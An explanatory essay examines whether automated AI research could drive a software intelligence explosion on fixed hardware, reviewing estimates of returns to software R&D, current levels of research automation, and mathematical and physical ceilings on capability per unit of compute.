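# Physical limits on AI capability per unit of hardware, and whether returns to software research can last

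## The question: how much better can software get on the same computers?

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves partly because developers buy more and faster computers, and partly because researchers find ways to make the same computers do more. People in the field call the second kind of improvement software progress, using the word "software" very broadly. AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces them, so better software could conceivably do better research, which would yield still better software, without any new chips. But a given set of computers can perform only so many operations per second and hold only so much in memory. No program can make it indefinitely capable, so at some point research into better programs must stop producing gains. Nobody knows where that point is. It could be just above the level of a human expert or many factors of ten beyond it.

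### Hardware, software and effective compute

Hardware supplies computation, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers, and FLOP/s is how many of these a machine performs per second. More computation can make an AI system much more capable even when little else changes. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which was basically a scaled-up GPT-2. GPT-2's output was largely incoherent, but GPT-3 could hold a coherent conversation, write working code and translate between languages.

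Software here means everything besides hardware that determines what an AI system can do: the algorithms, the data, the training methods, the code, and the tools that developers build around a model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also includes better management of research. Some software advances reduce the computation needed for an existing ability, while others add a new one. For example, tuning on human feedback turned language models from predictors of internet text into assistants that answer questions.

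Researchers measure hardware and software progress on one scale using effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the software's efficiency relative to that of a reference year. Suppose a developer once trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. It now has ten times as many chips, so a training run of the same length performs 10^27 FLOP. Its software has also become ten times more efficient, meaning it needs a tenth of the computation for the same result. The new run is therefore equivalent to 10^28 FLOP with the old software, a hundredfold gain. If the chips had stayed the same, the gain would have been tenfold, all of it from software.

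The numbers get large, so writers count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, six OOMs are a factor of a million, and a doubling is about 0.3 OOMs. Because the gains multiply, the OOMs add, so the developer above gained two in all, one from chips and one from software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) equates roughly three OOMs of effective compute with a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, provided that the recent relation between compute and capability holds.

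Effective compute is a convenient but imperfect measure. The multiplication is accurate only if a software improvement is worth the same factor on any amount of hardware. But Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute and fairly small ones when it uses little. New abilities are also hard to express as a factor. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to converse, and Forethought sees no obvious way to measure how much progress that was.

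### Training and inference

An AI model requires computation at two stages, training and inference. During training, the developer uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. During inference, the finished model runs on actual tasks. Better software can make either stage more efficient. Training efficiency is how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of capability, and inference efficiency is how little it takes to run a trained model on a given task at a given quality.

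According to OpenAI figures that Forethought cites, the computation needed to train a leading image recogniser to a set performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and the computation needed to run one fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running. For language models, Forethought settles on a doubling time of about six months for both. This is a compromise between an estimate of slower progress, which leaves out improvements made after the main training run, and an estimate of faster progress, which also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

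For a developer that wants AI to do its research, higher inference efficiency lets the same chips run more copies of a model, and higher training efficiency lets them produce a better model.

Chan and colleagues estimated how many copies of an AI researcher OpenAI's computers could run. Those computers can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments that language models read and write. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers' worth of work, uncertain by about a factor of ten either way. This assumes models that are as good as expert researchers and need no more computing power to run than current ones. Doubling inference efficiency would then add another 20 million on the same machines.

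Twenty million AI researchers would still have to share the hardware with their own experiments. The portion of hardware used to test research ideas, rather than to run the AI researchers or train the final model, is usually called experiment compute. If the hardware is fixed, a developer can increase experiment compute only by taking chips from the other two uses, though better software may reduce the compute each experiment needs.

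### The loop, and why people study it on fixed hardware

The idea that machines might improve machines is older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a still better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

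Good's argument did not separate the machine's software from its hardware, as modern versions usually do. In the modern version, AI systems find better software, and developers run it on the chips they already have. This gives them more or better AI researchers, and these researchers find the next improvement. People slow this loop as long as they do much of the work, so most analyses start from full automation of AI research, the stage at which AI systems can do all the research work that people at an AI company do. Forethought calls such systems ASARA, for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". If progress then accelerates because AI is improving its own software, with no change in hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

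However, researchers find the easy improvements first, and each further one tends to take more work. Full automation would still bring a burst of progress because the workforce would be so much larger. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

Fixed hardware means a set of computers whose number, speed, memory and connections stay the same while the software changes. No developer is actually in that position, but the assumption is useful because software can improve much faster than hardware. A chip factory takes years to build, and even existing factories need many months to turn a new chip design into a useful stock of chips. In software, the main delay is training a new model, which Forethought estimates takes about three months. Adjusting an existing model takes much less time. Once an improved system is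 ready, its developer can use it for research almost immediately. A software loop could therefore repeat several times before the first new factory opened, so the assumption of fixed hardware is roughly true over that period.

The question also matters for policy. Many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips or setting thresholds for training computation, and Forethought warns that rapid software progress would quickly make these measures outdated.

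Real developers keep buying chips, so progress after full automation would probably be faster than a fixed-hardware analysis implies. For the same reason, a limit on software alone would not limit AI as a whole.

### How far automation has come

By late 2026, AI systems do part of the work of AI research, with people still involved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work (an agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, step by step). People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided what to scale up. More than half of the four- to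 eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The share of delegated tasks that agents finish without help is rising quickly. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) gives figures from a second OpenAI report, from November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Some of the rise may reflect researchers learning what to delegate. Performance also varies by type of work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, and inference efficiency depends on that coding work.

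None of this measures progress itself. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from METR, an outside evaluator that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Rundown AI reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. Lorica adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators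 found most informative. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close to it.

### The argument from a ceiling

Suppose the threshold is crossed. Fixed hardware then gives a reason to expect the acceleration to stop, and the reasoning has four steps.

1. Fixed hardware has a ceiling, a best capability that any software could achieve on it, since a finite memory can hold only finitely many different programs.
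2. At the ceiling, returns to software research are zero, because further effort has nothing left to find.
3. Acceleration that comes from software alone must therefore end.
4. How much capability AI gains before it ends depends on the ceiling's distance from human-level AI and on how early returns begin to fall.

The third step is a little stronger than it looks. Researchers measure returns with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Under full automation, progress accelerates while r is above one and slows when r is below it. If r starts above one, it has to pass one before it reaches zero at the ceiling. Acceleration therefore ends short of the ceiling, unless returns hold up until the very last improvement and then collapse. Software could keep improving for a long time after acceleration ends, but more and more slowly.

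Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, want governments to prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion. But they write in their fifth note that r "must eventually drop below 1", because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits. They add that how much progress is possible before then is uncertain, and they give no figure.

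That leaves the fourth step as the source of disagreement, and the possible answers vary enormously. If the ceiling were one OOM above the first fully automated research system, software could improve by a little more than three doublings. That would be a large gain compared with most technologies, but institutions could quite possibly absorb it. If the ceiling were 12 OOMs above, there would be room for about 40 doublings. Forethought observes that more distant limits also give progress longer to accelerate, so it reaches a higher top speed.

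Even if the ceiling is distant, returns could fall below one while most of the room for improvement remains, perhaps because experiments become the bottleneck. Forethought finds fairly plausible a scenario in which a rapid software explosion slows after about three OOMs, although its essay puts the total room for software improvement at very roughly 12. Someone living through those three OOMs would have trouble telling whether the ceiling was near or research had merely become harder.

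"Human-level" is an imprecise baseline. An AI system might match expert researchers while using far more computation to learn than they did, and the human brain would then be proof that more efficient learning is possible. Several estimates therefore start from human lifetime learning, the computation a brain performs between birth and expert adulthood. Forethought estimates this at about 10^24 FLOP.

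## Returns to software R&D and the threshold of one

The measure of returns to research, r, comes from growth economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues describe economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. In many fields, they found that research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Growth continues as ideas get harder to find because more people look for them.

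### The equation behind r

Most models of a software intelligence explosion use some version of one equation. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace it to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to model the productivity of a whole economy. Applied to software, it reads:

dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and speed. The constant c only sets the units.

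The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software:

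(1/A) · dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

If β is 1, a team that improves software at 40% a year will manage only 20% a year once the software is twice as good. To keep up the old rate, the team has to grow.

While people do the research, research effort grows because employers hire more researchers. If effort grows at a steady rate, software eventually does too, and λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of software. The ratio λ/β, called r, therefore equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Cumulative effort then grows at the same rate as current effort, so r is also the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative effort.

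Progress continues when r is below one as long as the workforce keeps growing. In the figures that Erdil and colleagues use for the United States, productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research input grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27.

### Closing the loop

Full automation makes the workforce depend on the software. If A doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so E equals kA, where k is another constant. Putting kA in place of E gives:

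(1/A) · dA/dt = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

Only A changes on the right-hand side. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above one, the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, software grows exponentially at a constant rate.

The simple case where λ is 1 shows why the threshold is one. Suppose the AI researchers double the total research ever done. Software and the workforce both grow by a factor of 2^r. Doubling the total again requires twice as much work as before. If r is 2, four times as many researchers do that work, so it takes half as long. If r is 0.5, only 1.4 times as many researchers do it, so it takes 1.4 times as long.

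Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. These are averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 for three branches of AI, and they give an r of about 1.39. The gap between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold rise in the growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings. If the first one takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

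The example assumes that r stays the same while software improves about 360-fold, or 2.6 OOMs. If r stayed the same indefinitely, infinitely many doublings, taking 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, would fit into about 19 months. Software would become infinitely good two months after the tenfold speed-up. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at this extreme, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

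The timing is also much less certain than the direction. Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly depends on the difference between them. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) sets λ at 0.6. With that value and the same r, a tenfold speed-up would take about 37 months and require about 20 doublings of software, a million-fold improvement (6 OOMs). A ceiling 4 OOMs away would therefore prevent the tenfold speed-up if λ is 0.6, but might allow it if λ is 1.40.

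Historical data help little in choosing between the two. When research effort and its output both grow at steady rates, many combinations of λ and β fit equally well as long as their ratio is right. In the American productivity data, effort and output are so closely correlated that, by Erdil and colleagues' calculation, 67 annual observations are only about as informative as three for estimating λ and β separately.

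### What counts as a doubling of software

The derivation assumed that doubling A doubles the research workforce. This is exactly true if A measures inference efficiency. Forethought uses this measure, counting one doubling of software each time a developer becomes able to run twice as many copies of its AI in parallel on the same hardware.

But software research also produces more capable models, and no one can directly count how many extra copies a gain in capability is worth. Forethought therefore treats a gain as one doubling of software if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would.

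Applying this rule requires converting an improvement in a model's ability into an equivalent increase in the number of copies. Suppose a developer doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a model with twice the effective compute. Forethought cites small machine-learning experiments suggesting that the better model is worth 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggesting 2.5. It settles on 2, so it counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. It therefore assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, although it puts the doubling time of training efficiency at six.

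Chan and colleagues are less confident that such a conversion is possible. They assume, more simply, that effective research labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, but call this assumption potentially questionable. Even a very large number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

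If more AI researchers cannot substitute for more capable ones, an increase in capability may be worth far more than any fixed exchange rate allows, and r would be higher than the estimates suggest. The uncertainty also affects what the threshold means. Existing estimates for AI mostly use training efficiency, because that is what researchers have measured. An r of 1.2 for training efficiency means that doubling research effort more than doubles training efficiency, but the research workforce also more than doubles only if the exchange rate is close to one or higher.

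### Estimates from past research

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. A researcher with frequent measurements of both can instead fit the full equation and allow for random variation. Erdil and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method if only an average growth rate is available. This method starts with a wide range of plausible values for λ and β and narrows that range using the available data.

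All these methods need a measure of research effort, which is difficult to choose. For computer chess, one could count only the people who work on leading programs, or everyone who researches game-playing software. In a young field the narrower group usually grows faster because it starts smaller, and faster growth in effort gives a lower estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill use the number of papers published in each branch of AI. This omits work in neighbouring fields that also contributes, and Chan and colleagues point out that the error could go in either direction.

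Measures of software quality have the same weakness as effective compute, because the value of an innovation can depend on the scale of the hardware. An innovation may also help on one narrow test but not on a broader one. Any single efficiency figure averages over these differences.

Even a long record may not show that the chosen measure of research effort affects productivity. Erdil and colleagues refitted Bloom and colleagues' data on the American economy. They estimated r at about 0.25, close to the original 0.32, but could not statistically reject a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers has no effect on productivity. Someone who already believes that research drives productivity can still use the estimate of r, but the data only weakly support that belief.

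Chess has the best data of any kind of software that Erdil and colleagues studied. Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, has a public record of how much each update improved its playing strength. They converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work by the institute where the three researchers worked, reports an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is below one, but not by enough to rule out a true value above one. Because effort is counted in tests, the estimate partly measures returns to experiments, so it may not apply to a workforce that has many more researchers but no more hardware.

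The team also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming (a method of optimisation) and programs that solve logic puzzles known as SAT problems. The median estimate was above one in all four, but the researchers had only one average growth rate for software in each. None of the results was statistically significant, and Epoch AI gives more weight to chess.

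Ho and Whitfill's later central estimates, as listed by Tadepalli, are also above one, at 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above one. The interval for vision extends down to 0.73, and the one for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71. These figures come from years in which computing power was also growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from hardware. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower when hardware is fixed.

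### How Forethought gets from 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought tries to correct for such differences between past research and a fully automated loop. It starts from an earlier Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled, and then makes five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | – | 1.4 |
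| Better training efficiency also gives more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | rough judgement | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware no longer grows | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software moves closer to its ceiling before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The two upward adjustments nearly triple the original figure, and the three downward ones more than cancel that increase. Most of these numbers are judgements, and fairly small changes to them move the result across the threshold. For example, Forethought uses 2 as the exchange rate for capability, a compromise between 1.7 and 2.5. With 1.7, the same adjustments give a result of about 1.0, and with 2.5 they give about 1.5.

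Forethought gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around its median for returns to software R&D, with a roughly 60% probability that they exceed one. At the lower end, full automation would bring a burst of progress that then faded, while at the upper end progress would accelerate sharply until returns fell.

As a check, Forethought estimates r without counting capability gains. Improvements in training efficiency carry over only partly to inference, which lowers the starting figure from 1.4 to about 1. Forethought then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 because developers have other ways to run a finished model with less compute, such as removing unneeded parameters or storing results for reuse. It concludes that r is still fairly likely to exceed one. However, this check leaves out the three downward adjustments in the main calculation, and applying them in the same proportions would reduce the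 range to roughly 0.3 to 0.6. On Forethought's numbers, the case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Tadepalli avoids an overall exchange rate by treating efficiency and capability separately. In this model, AI research consists of many tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research output a unit of compute produces on those tasks. The number of human researchers and the amount of compute are fixed. Doing one task very well only partly makes up for doing another badly.

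If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, with half the tasks automated, even unlimited AI labour would raise output only about sixfold. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the same computing power still supplies the same total AI labour, so each task gets less of it. Sustained acceleration therefore requires returns above one for both efficiency and capability, and the lower of the two eventually determines the pace.

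The efficiency return works like the r in the earlier studies. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has been doubling about 1.33 times a year and the research staff of leading AI companies about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

Tadepalli estimates the capability return from METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Based on the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates 60% of the work that people still have to do. The number of tasks that only people can do limits how much research is possible, and the capability return measures how quickly this limit rises as research effort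 grows. Tadepalli estimates this return at 3.45, far above the threshold of one. A faster trend, such as the three-month doubling time since 2024 that Chan and colleagues cite, would raise the capability return further without changing the efficiency return.

All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of them from plausible ranges. Both returns were above one in 49% of the draws, only the capability return in 37%, only the efficiency return in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

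A more robust finding is that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because it had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Efficiency is also the main source of uncertainty. Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth combines four estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. Half the weight goes to an estimate based on falling prices for running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Used alone, it would give an efficiency return of about 1.4. Another, which counts only innovations that help equally at any scale of hardware, would give about 0.1.

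The model has important gaps. It includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for their experiments. It also never reaches full automation, because people always keep some share of tasks. An AI that judges research directions better than any human counts only as a more efficient worker on that task. The model therefore still converts quality into quantity within each task, though Tadepalli finds this easier to accept than the same conversion for research as a whole.

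### What a measured r leaves open

The main estimates cover different fields and measure different things, as the table shows.

| Source | What improves | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | Productivity of the US economy | 0.32 | – |
| Erdil and colleagues | Productivity of the US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computing time needed in chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
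| Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Training efficiency, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | AI software, in equivalent copies | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency on automated tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The central estimates for AI are all above one, but most of the ranges include one. On this evidence, acceleration after full automation is plausible but far from certain.

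The estimates in the table don't show how long it would last, because they all come from past growth. The equation extends them into the future by assuming, for convenience, that λ and β stay constant however good the software becomes. Even a perfect fit to past data would not show that this assumption holds for software a million times better.

Measured r may not show how much software can still improve. If two kinds of software have both doubled in efficiency 1.5 times for each doubling of research effort, and returns have not yet begun to fall in either, both have a measured r of 1.5, even if one has 3 OOMs of improvement left and the other has 12. The records available for AI are also short. The price data behind half of Tadepalli's efficiency figure run from April 2024 to November 2025. At the estimated rate, efficiency improved about sixfold in that time, which is less than one OOM.

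Forethought's estimate allows for a ceiling, but the distance to that ceiling is a separate guess rather than something derived from the growth data.

A low r also does not mean that a ceiling is close. Stockfish improved greatly between 2013 and 2024 with an estimated r below one, and the American economy kept growing with an r of about a third. In both cases there was still room for progress, though it took ever more research effort.

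## Why capability on fixed hardware has a ceiling

The ceiling argument starts from the premise that any fixed set of computers has a maximum capability. A short counting argument proves this premise.

### The counting argument

A computer's memory consists of switches, each holding one bit, a 0 or a 1. Two switches have four possible settings, three have eight, and M switches have 2^M. A program is one setting of the whole memory at the moment the machine starts. That setting includes an AI model's trained parameters, its tools and any stored data, since these must fit in memory too. A machine with M bits of memory can therefore start with at most 2^M different pieces of software.

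On a test with fixed tasks, a scoring rule and a time limit, every program gets some score, or some average score if chance plays a part. Because only a finite number of programs fit on the machine, there is a highest score, and no software research can exceed it on that machine. Without the time limit, a slow computer would have the same ceiling as a fast one with equal memory.

The same reasoning applies to learning. Suppose the test gives the machine three months to train a model on a fixed body of data, and examiners then grade the model. Some training program earns the highest possible grade. Training efficiency also has a limit, because the number of operations a program needs to reach a given grade is a positive whole number, and any collection of positive whole numbers has a smallest member.

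For some machines the ceiling is below human ability. Imagine a pocket calculator with 4,000 bits of memory, and a doctor who knows the answers to 100,000 yes-or-no medical questions. Suppose the answers follow no pattern. A simple program could store 4,000 answers and guess the rest, which would get about 52% right. A better program could use the same bits to store a rough summary of the whole list. According to information theory, the best possible result is about 62%. Real medical facts do follow patterns, so a real program could do somewhat better, but no software could make the calculator as capable as the doctor.

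The counting argument shows that a best program exists, but it doesn't help anyone find it. An AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory has 640 billion bits, so the number of possible programs has about 190 billion digits. Researchers can examine only a tiny fraction of them, and the best program they find may be much worse than the best possible one. In that case, returns to research could effectively reach zero while capability is still below the true ceiling.

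The ceiling also depends on how capability is measured. A program that uses all its memory for chess will do badly at medicine, so defining a ceiling on general capability requires deciding how much each task counts. The natural measure for a software intelligence explosion is performance on AI research.

### Limits from physics

Physics limits how many operations a machine can perform per second and per joule of energy. People often confuse this with a mathematical limit on how much a program can achieve with those operations.

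The best-known physical limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so erasing roughly 3 × 10^20 bits takes at least one joule.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note for Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit to estimate the maximum number of operations per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it erases at least eight bits. They assume ten, to include some intermediate steps, and get a maximum of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, which leaves about 6.5 orders of magnitude of possible improvement. They expect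 chips of the present kind to achieve only about two of those. Reversible circuits, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

Physical limits on speed are even further from current hardware. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10^50 bits per second. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy determines how quickly it can change from one distinguishable state to another. In 2000 Seth Lloyd applied this rule to all the energy in a kilogram of matter, given by E = mc², and got a similar figure of about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. A current AI chip performs on the order of 10^15.

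These limits apply to chips that engineers might build, and have almost no bearing on how much software could improve on existing chips. So Davidson and colleagues count the 6.5 OOMs as room for better chips and estimate the room for better software separately.

Sorting shows why the energy used per operation is separate from the number of operations a task needs. A program that alphabetizes a million names by comparing every possible pair makes about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. It needs at most 19 million comparisons. On the same chip, with the same energy per comparison, merge sort's comparisons use about 26,000 times less energy. This saving would be possible even if the chip had already reached Landauer's limit.

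Merge sort does run into a mathematical limit. A million names can be arranged in 1,000,000! orders (the product of all whole numbers up to a million). Each comparison has two possible results, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. Any method based on comparisons therefore needs at least log2(1,000,000!) of them in the worst case, or about 18.5 million. Switching to merge sort gained 4.4 OOMs, and a better comparison method could save at most another 3%.

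A program can get around even this limit, because the proof covers only methods that compare items with each other. It can instead sort names by dealing them into piles according to their letters, as a postal worker sorts mail.

### How fully software can use a chip

Some limits on software have a definite value. A chip's peak speed is the rate it would reach if all its arithmetic units were always busy. No program can exceed that speed, and most run far below it.

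In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argue that software, algorithms and hardware architecture will have to supply much of the future growth in computer performance, because transistors cannot get much smaller. They illustrate the possible gains by multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers. The table gives one set of timings for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Each version of the program from the fourth onwards adds a change to the one before.

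| Version | Seconds | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | under 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 0.09% |
| Compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 0.3% |
| Loops spread over all processor cores | 3.0 | 5% |
| Matrices divided into small blocks | 1.3 | 13% |
| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 23% |
| Vector instructions, chosen by hand | 0.39 | 42% |

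Every version performs the same 137 billion arithmetic operations. Python is slow because it interprets each instruction while the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program in advance. Reordering the loops lets the processor read numbers in the order they are stored in memory. Small blocks fit into the fast memory next to each core, and each vector instruction carries out several operations at once.

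Together the changes cut the running time from nearly six hours to under half a second, a speedup of about 53,000 times, or 4.7 orders of magnitude. But the final code already runs at 42% of the hardware's peak speed, so further tuning can make it at most 2.4 times faster. Intel's professionally tuned library reached 40% of peak on the same task.

*There's Plenty of Room at the Top* describes such gains as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns. Neglected code may have several orders of magnitude of improvement left, while heavily used code has little. Most of the computation in today's AI models is matrix multiplication, which developers already run through tuned libraries. A developer whose chips work at 40% of peak could gain at most a factor of 2.5 by using them better.

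Developers can also make each number shorter. Models commonly store each parameter in 16 bits or fewer. Halving the length halves the memory the parameters need, and can roughly double the speed if the chip has circuits for the shorter format. Going from 16 bits to one takes four halvings, so the gain is at most about 16-fold, and the model usually loses some accuracy. On fixed hardware the gain in speed may be smaller, because software cannot add circuits that the chip lacks. For a developer starting at 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, better use of the chip could yield at most a factor of 2.5 and shorter numbers a factor of 16, for a combined factor of 40, or 1.6 OOMs.

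### What a model can store and predict

A parameter stored in 8 bits cannot hold more than 8 bits of knowledge. A model with a trillion such parameters therefore holds at most a terabyte, about as much as a million books of plain text. Real models hold less knowledge because their parameters also have to encode skills such as grammar and arithmetic. This limit rules out expert-level capability on a pocket calculator, which has too little memory. A large data centre has far more memory than it would need to store what any one expert knows, so storage alone doesn't cap its capability near the human level.

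Prediction also has a limit. Developers train language models to predict the next piece of a text and measure the error as a loss, which is the average surprise per piece. If a text reports the result of a fair coin toss, no model can do better on average than to give each side a 50% chance, and its loss is then one bit whichever side came up. Ordinary writing contains many details that the preceding words don't determine, such as a stranger's name or a telephone number. The loss therefore has a floor above zero, although recent models are still reducing the loss.

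However, a small amount of loss above that floor may represent a great deal of ability. Suppose a text gives a very large number, followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. The primes are not random, but to predict them a model would have to factor the number, which people cannot do unaided and which may take even computers an impractical amount of time. The lowest achievable loss on fixed hardware is therefore somewhat higher than the randomness of the text alone would imply, but it could still correspond to abilities far beyond those of any human.

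### Minimum running times, proved and assumed

For most tasks, finding a method that needs fewer operations could bring the largest improvement. Mathematicians have proved a minimum number of operations for some tasks, often from the fact that a program has to read its input. For example, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects every point in a network. A program has to check every link, because any link it skips might belong in the tree, so its running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of links.

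In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan published an algorithm that meets this minimum on average by making random choices. For decades, no one knew whether an algorithm could do so without random choices. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one that does, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Later researchers may make the algorithm faster by a constant factor, but they cannot make its running time grow more slowly with the size of the network.

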